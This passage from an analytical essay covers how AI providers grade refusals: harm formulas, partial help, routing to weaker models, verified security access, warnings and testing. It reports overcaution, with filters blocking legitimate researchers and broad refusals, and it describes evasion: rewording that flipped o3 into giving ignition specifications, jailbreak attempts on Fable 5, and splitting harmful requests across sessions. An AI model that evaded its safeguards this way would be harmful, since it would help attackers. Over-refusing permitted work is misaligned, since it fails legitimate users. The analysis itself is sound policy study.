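3. Give each remaining level a response, such as full help, partial help, an answer from a weaker model, or help for verified users only.
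4. Test the policy on some users before extending it to the rest.

### Ranking requests by the harm that help adds

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI graded the harm in its models' answers on four levels of severity, from negligible to high. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic also considers what is available from other sources, such as search engines. Its concern is help with serious harm that a malicious user could not have got from those sources.

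A simple formula combines severity with this comparison:

added harm = p × (q₁ − q₀) × D

Here p is the share of people making the request who intend harm, q₁ is their chance of succeeding with the model's help, q₀ is their chance of succeeding after a refusal, and D is the damage if they succeed. The table uses invented numbers to apply the formula to the three requests about a break-in and one for help with a dangerous virus.

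| Request | Intend harm (p) | Succeed with help (q₁) | Succeed after refusal (q₀) | Damage (D) | Added harm per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain one command | 0.1% | 2.1% | 2.0% | $100,000 | $0.10 |
| Analyse the whole log | 0.5% | 3% | 2% | $100,000 | $5 |
| Write an attack tool | 50% | 10% | 5% | $100,000 | $2,500 |
| Help make a dangerous virus | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.01% | $1 trillion | $10,000 |

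The virus request ranks highest even though only one person in 10,000 who makes it intends harm, which helps explain why providers restrict biology so broadly. The estimate for this request is the least reliable, because nobody can measure such small chances. Even experts often disagree about the middle of the scale, so a few wide levels are safer than many narrow ones.

It is easy to set q₀ too high. A committed attacker refused by one model will probably get the tool from another, but many opportunistic users will not bother. Many of the people who had Grok edit photographs of women were opportunistic users, since other software was already available.

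### Choosing the absolute refusals

The law requires some refusals. The EU's ban on AI "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, has applied since 2 December 2026 and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. A provider in the EU cannot fulfil such a request, even if the user would otherwise go elsewhere.

Providers choose other absolute refusals themselves. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which gives security professionals wider access, still bars everyone from mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion and election interference. It also bars any request with a stated malicious intent. OpenAI has a similar rule. If a user says they want to blow up a building, its models should refuse even general information that they would give to anyone else. This rule hardly affects honest users, but an attacker can avoid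 it by not mentioning the plan.

The list should be short, because a long one comes close to uniform refusal.

### Responses for the three requests

| Request | Any user | Verified professional | If the user keeps asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain one command | Full explanation | Full explanation | No action |
| Analyse the whole log | Order of events, accounts affected and repairs, but no reusable version of the attack | Full analysis, including any malware | Suggest verification |
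| Write an attack tool | Refusal with a reason, and an offer to help secure the user's own systems | Help for testers who have the company's permission | Warning, then tighter limits, then suspension |

The log already contains the attacker's commands, so explaining them gives a malicious user little they don't have. A model can therefore give an unverified user a lot of help with understanding the log, as long as it doesn't repair or improve the attack.

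Anthropic's current rules only partly fit this ladder. Anthropic lets all users review code and sort through security alerts, but warns that filters may interrupt malware analysis. It lists incident response, which includes analyzing an attack log, among the uses of verified access. A defender without verification could therefore get help with part of the log and then be refused help with the rest.

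### Partial help

People dislike partial help much less than a flat refusal. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 participants rate eight chatbot replies each, 3,840 in total. Participants read a question and imagined a harmless or malicious reason for asking it, such as wanting classic jokes for a coffee-table book or to offend people. They then saw a flat refusal, a refusal with an explanation, a refusal that offered related information, partial help or full help.

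Partial help gave general information without details anyone could act on. It cut negative perceptions by more than half compared with a bare refusal, and it was the best-liked alternative to full help whatever motive people imagined. Yet the nine models studied seldom used it, and several programs that score answers during training ranked it last. The RefusalBench results show that partial help has since become more common.

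These ratings don't show that partial help keeps users. The participants were Americans playing a role in single exchanges, and they said whether they would use the chatbot again without actually having to choose. The researchers also designed the partial answers to be vague and to hide that anything was missing, which they call an "illusion of compliance". If a model reading an attack log lists four of seven stolen passwords and doesn't mention the omission, the defender may leave the other three in use. A provider should tell users what it has left out, but that may make partial help less popular. The reply in the study closest to this open approach, a refusal that offered related information, was rated lower than partial help.

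OpenAI has trained models to give partial help. Whether its earlier model o3 answered a request depended mostly on the user's apparent intent, so small changes in wording could reverse the decision. Yuan and colleagues asked o3 for the wiring and battery needed to ignite firework material at a distance. It gave full specifications when the request was phrased like an engineering problem but refused when the request began by asking how to light the material, although both versions asked for the same information.

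With "safe completions", OpenAI instead trained its models to judge the answer by whether it would make a harmful act materially easier. A model can answer fully, keep to general guidance, or refuse and suggest something safer. For instance, it can answer a question about how thieves steal cars with an overview of well-known methods but no instructions.

During training, the reward for each answer is its helpfulness score multiplied by its safety score, both from 0 to 1. Suppose detailed instructions for stealing a car score 1 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, an overview scores 0.6 and 1, and a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1. The rewards are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, so the model learns to give the overview. But if the grader rates the instructions 0.7 for safety, their reward is 0.7 and the model learns to give them instead. The method therefore depends on the grader lowering the safety score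 for harmful detail enough to outweigh the added helpfulness.

Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model that differed only in whether they were trained to give safe completions or to refuse, using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. Safe completions made answers safer when the user's purpose was unclear, and more helpful overall. Human reviewers judged 90% of the new version's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained version, and found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The new version was slightly less safe on openly malicious requests about illicit acts, though the researchers, who work for OpenAI, think most of the extra failures were minor. They did not measure whether users stayed with the model.

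OpenAI has since extended safe completions. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of a model's actions as well as its writing, along with stricter limits for users under 18. The company also trained a second, more cautious boundary for accounts it considers higher risk. At that setting, the model refuses most cybersecurity requests that could serve either attack or defence. For a user flagged by mistake, this is close to uniform refusal and gives them a strong reason to leave.

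In biology tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. The refusal gradient, which is the difference between these two rates, still rose from about 65 to 78 points, so Astra's policy is both stricter and more graded.

A provider can also make its refusals more useful without changing which requests it refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026) does this by steering a model to add explanations and safer alternatives. This avoids the risk of revealing too much, but the user still does not get what they asked for.

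### Routing to a weaker model

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and told users when it did so. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The company admitted that its filters would catch harmless requests, and defended this as necessary to release the model quickly.

A fallback model can keep a user who would leave over a refusal. Suppose an answer is worth 10 to the user from the best hosted model, 8 from the fallback and 7 from an open-weight model. The user is better off switching to the open-weight model if refused, but staying if given the fallback. If the fallback is only slightly better than what anyone can download, it also gives an attacker little extra help. The provider has to upgrade the fallback as open-weight models improve, or users will no longer have a reason to stay.

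The fallback model, Opus, can also refuse. When it does, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* advises users to reword the request or, for defensive security work, apply for verification. The filters check files and search results as well as the user's message, so an attack log can trigger a switch even if the question about it is harmless. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user changes it back, after which the same log may trigger another switch.

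Anthropic charges for some blocked requests, including those its biology filter stops before the model has written anything. The company says that charging disrupts coordinated attacks on its safeguards and that it does so in the categories where false positives are rarest. The charge is a small penalty that does not rise with severity, so a student whom the filter stops by mistake pays on the same basis as someone seeking a weapon.

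At launch, Fable 5 sent almost all biology requests to the weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company later cut these switches by about 85%. Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what the filter should catch, consulted experts and retrained the filter. People asking about symptoms or laboratory results now see far fewer switches, but Anthropic still does not consider Fable 5 usable for professional biology research. The company estimated that avoiding the early false positives would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

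Users need to know when a provider has limited their answer. Fable 5's safeguards on requests about developing leading AI models were invisible at first. Hacker News' *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* reproduces the company's promise to show users every switch. Someone who gets a worse answer without notice may blame the model's ability and rely on work that a better model would have done correctly.

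### Verified access for professionals

Verification lets a provider give different answers to the same request. The provider checks an identity or an organisation instead of relying on a stated purpose. In Anthropic's security programme, the terms updated in October 2026 set three levels:

| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Organisations and individuals on paid plans | Two days |
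| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, attack tools | Organisations only, up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations only, up to 25 users | None; the US government takes part in the review |

Under this graded response, users must provide more evidence to get help that could do more harm. An individual needs a government ID for Defense Access. A small testing firm without industry credentials needs a year-old business registration, two certified testers and proof of recent work to get help with attack tools.

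OpenAI runs similar programmes, and verification greatly raised completion rates in its tests. Without verification, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a demonstration that a flaw is exploitable, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue, a level of access for verified defenders. Its completion rate for authorised attack exercises rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Some limits remained, as it fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a separate test of arbitrary cybersecurity requests, even with this access. These tests measure whether defenders can work, not whether verified users misuse their access. OpenAI lists compromised trusted accounts among the threats it plans for.

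Security researchers have complained about being blocked before they are verified. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in April that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had suddenly begun to block work on software flaws that it had helped with days earlier. Some researchers got approval quickly, including one writing for AppSec Santa (2026) who was blocked in the morning and approved that afternoon.

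A two-day wait for approval is reasonable for planned work, but the Hugging Face intrusion took place over a weekend. Defenders therefore need to apply before an incident, and those who don't expect one probably won't. A provider could issue short-term emergency approvals for reading logs, since helping with that adds little harm.

Some legitimate users can't qualify. Anthropic's programme excludes people on its free plan, and a freelance tester cannot get Red Team Access as an individual. A security firm needs separate approval to use its access for clients. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, whose terms date from the GPT-5.5 period, forbids using the programme to serve outside customers. OpenAI also restricts access in places it considers high risk and limits its biology programme to vetted organisations. Students, hobbyists and researchers in poorer countries are likely to find these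 conditions hardest to meet. For them, a graded policy may still amount to refusal of everything above the mildest level.

A provider can reduce this problem by using what it already knows about an account. Anthropic uses various signs of trustworthiness to help determine whether its Opus models block a request. This spares users the paperwork, but they cannot easily find out which signs count or get a mistake corrected.

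### Warnings, suspensions and reports to police

The best evidence on warnings comes from efforts to stop people looking for child sexual abuse material. In a randomised trial published in 2022, the criminologist Jeremy Prichard and colleagues set up a decoy website that advertised "barely legal" pornography. Men who saw a warning when they tried to enter were less likely to continue than men who saw none. The trial used legal material as a stand-in, so people set on finding illegal material might respond differently.

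A larger test took place on Pornhub's British site, which began showing a warning in 2022 when someone searched for terms linked to child abuse. In many cases a chatbot also told people where to get help to stop. Researchers at the University of Tasmania reported in 2024 that in 82% of the sessions that set off the warning once, the user did not search for such material again. Pornhub also blocked the results, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of the warning from that of the block. They also couldn't see whether people searched on another site.

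These results suggest that a warning can stop some people who have already begun looking for something severe. An AI provider can add one to a refusal at almost no cost. The provider should reserve warnings for severe requests, because people who see them after ordinary questions will learn to ignore them.

If a user persists, the provider can act on the account. OpenAI may add monitoring, tighten filters, invite the user to seek verification, restrict the most dangerous abilities, or suspend or ban the account. It calls such enforcement "a coarse tool" because many requests can serve either attack or defence. A business that builds an app on OpenAI's models can label each end user's requests, so OpenAI can restrict one person without cutting off the app's other users.

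The order of these steps matters because a ban leaves the user with nothing to lose by changing models. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported biological weapons development. In a case that serious, the provider should not keep helping users just so it can monitor them. But when someone has asked once for an attack tool, a warning and closer monitoring give the provider more influence over that person than a ban would.

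A report to the police is the only sanction a provider has that can affect someone who has already left its service. American law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material they find. Where the law doesn't require a report, a provider has to weigh the crime it might prevent against the harm of having the police investigate an innocent user. It should have a person read the conversation first, and report only when there is a specific victim, target or plan. If people believe a provider reports users too readily, those with private questions will also have a reason to run a model at home.

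### When a firm refusal is better

In *Why Don't We Put Handguns in the Convenience Aisle?*, the security writer Miessler (2026) argues for friction between a harmful impulse and the act. Handguns and fentanyl are available around the world, but supermarkets don't put them next to the sweets. Similarly, he accepts that some models will help people hack, plan terrorism or kill a spouse, but he doesn't want the models that billions of people use to do so. He still wants open models to be at least as good as closed ones.

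His argument is strongest for impulsive acts, because the impulse may pass in the time it takes to find another model. The results with warnings offer some support. But all his examples are severe requests, which a model with a graded policy would also refuse. Refusing mild requests protects people only if mild help often leads to something worse. If it doesn't, refusal leads people to set up a second model, so they face less delay the next time they have an impulse.

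Broad refusals are also harder to argue with. If a model helps with some attack tools but not others, a user can keep changing the story until the request seems to be permitted. When Fable 5 launched with wide cybersecurity filters, an outside tester found that it complied with no harmful single-message requests, with or without any of 30 public jailbreaks. In more than 1,000 hours of paid attempts, outsiders found no jailbreak that worked across all topics, although the British AI Security Institute made progress towards one. The filters were new as well as broad, so their breadth may not fully explain these results.

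A harder problem is that users can combine low-risk answers into help with serious harm. OpenAI warns that someone can spread individually permissible steps over several sessions, accounts and products. A user might ask separately how to scan a network, test a password and copy files, without ever asking for an attack tool.

How much this weakens a graded policy depends on how many answers the attacker needs. Suppose making a weapon takes 20 answers and a filter has a 20% chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 get through is 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%. OpenAI reasons similarly about biological weapons, worrying less about a single bad answer than about repeated, tailored help. The calculation fails if the attacker can reword a blocked request and try again without consequences, or send it to another model. A provider should therefore judge whole conversations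 and, where it can, the history of an account. On subjects where a few answers are enough to cause a catastrophe, it should also refuse some mild requests.

### Why liability can lead to too many refusals

A provider may refuse more than is good for society because it pays for some of the harm its answers do but receives little of the benefit. Suppose that answering the request to analyse the log is worth $50 to the average user and earns the provider 5 cents. In the earlier table, 0.5% of those who ask intend harm, 3% of those succeed with help, and each success does $100,000 of damage, so the harm done with the model's help averages $15 per request. If the provider expects to pay 1% of that in lawsuits and lost business, each answer costs it 15 cents, which is more than it earns, and it does better to refuse.

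Society loses $50 of help from the refusal and avoids $5 of harm, because two-thirds of those attacks would have succeeded anyway. The provider still counts the full $15, because a victim can sue it over an attack made with its model but not over one that followed its refusal. It therefore doesn't count the harm when a refused user turns to an unrestricted model.

Too little liability produces the opposite mistake. With the attack tool, a provider that expected to pay nothing would earn 5 cents by giving help that adds $2,500 of harm. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that Anthropic blocked its five worrying biology cases although no law required it to. Courts could come closer to the right incentive by holding providers responsible only for the harm their help added. But courts would then have to estimate what the attacker would have done after a refusal, which researchers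 have so far failed to measure.

### Testing a change

Suppose a provider wants to relax its refusals of log analysis. It can run a staggered test, randomly dividing users into four groups and moving one group to the new policy each month. The users still waiting show what would have happened without the change. If the provider instead switched everyone at once and compared the months before and after, a rival's new model or a price cut might explain any difference. Staggering the change also lets the provider stop before it reaches everyone. Both policies refuse the attack tool, so the test never deliberately helps with severe misuse.

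The provider should track at least three outcomes:

- Departures. Some users close an account or stop using it, while others stay but take their security questions elsewhere, so the provider should count both.
- Severe requests, and how many of them the model answers. The number of requests may rise because more opportunistic users stay, so the number answered is the better measure of harm on the hosted model.
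- False refusals. Experts should read a random sample of refusals without knowing which policy produced them.

The judges and severity labels have to stay the same throughout. If the new filter also labels severity, a more lenient filter will make severe requests appear less common.

The size of the test depends on the size of the effect. For two groups with departure rates p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation for the number of users needed in each group is:

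n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The provider needs about 5,300 users per group to detect a fall in departures from 4% to 3%, and about 22,700 to detect a fall from 4% to 3.5%.

The test should include only users whom the change could affect. If only 5% of users send a log that the two policies would treat differently, a one-point effect on them averages out to 0.05 points across all users, and the test needs about 2.4 million users per group. To avoid this, the provider can run both filters on every request, apply one, and compare only users whose requests the filters would treat differently. It would find 5,300 such users among about 106,000.

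Employees of the same company tend to stay or leave together, so the provider should assign whole companies to a policy. Each user then adds less information, so the test needs more users. With 20 users per company and a correlation of 0.05 between users at the same company, the required number almost doubles, to about 10,300 per group.

Severe requests are so rare that a test large enough to detect a change in how many users leave will usually be too small to detect a change in how many make severe requests. The provider would need about 353,000 users per group to detect a fall from 0.10% to 0.08% of users. A smaller test can still catch a disaster if the provider decides in advance how many severe answers will end the test.

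### What the provider cannot see after a user leaves

A successful test would show that fewer people left, but not what happened to those who still did. They may have given up, moved to a competitor, downloaded an unrestricted model or opened another account under a different name. The provider can't see whether its refusal led to an attack elsewhere.

The test can still put an upper limit on part of the benefit. If departures fall from 4% to 3% among 5,300 affected users, the new policy has kept about 53 people who would otherwise have left. Even if one in ten of them would have gone on to severe misuse elsewhere, the policy has prevented about five cases. That number can go into the break-even calculation, against any harm from the extra help with logs. The limit does not cover people who kept their accounts and sent only the refused requests to another model.
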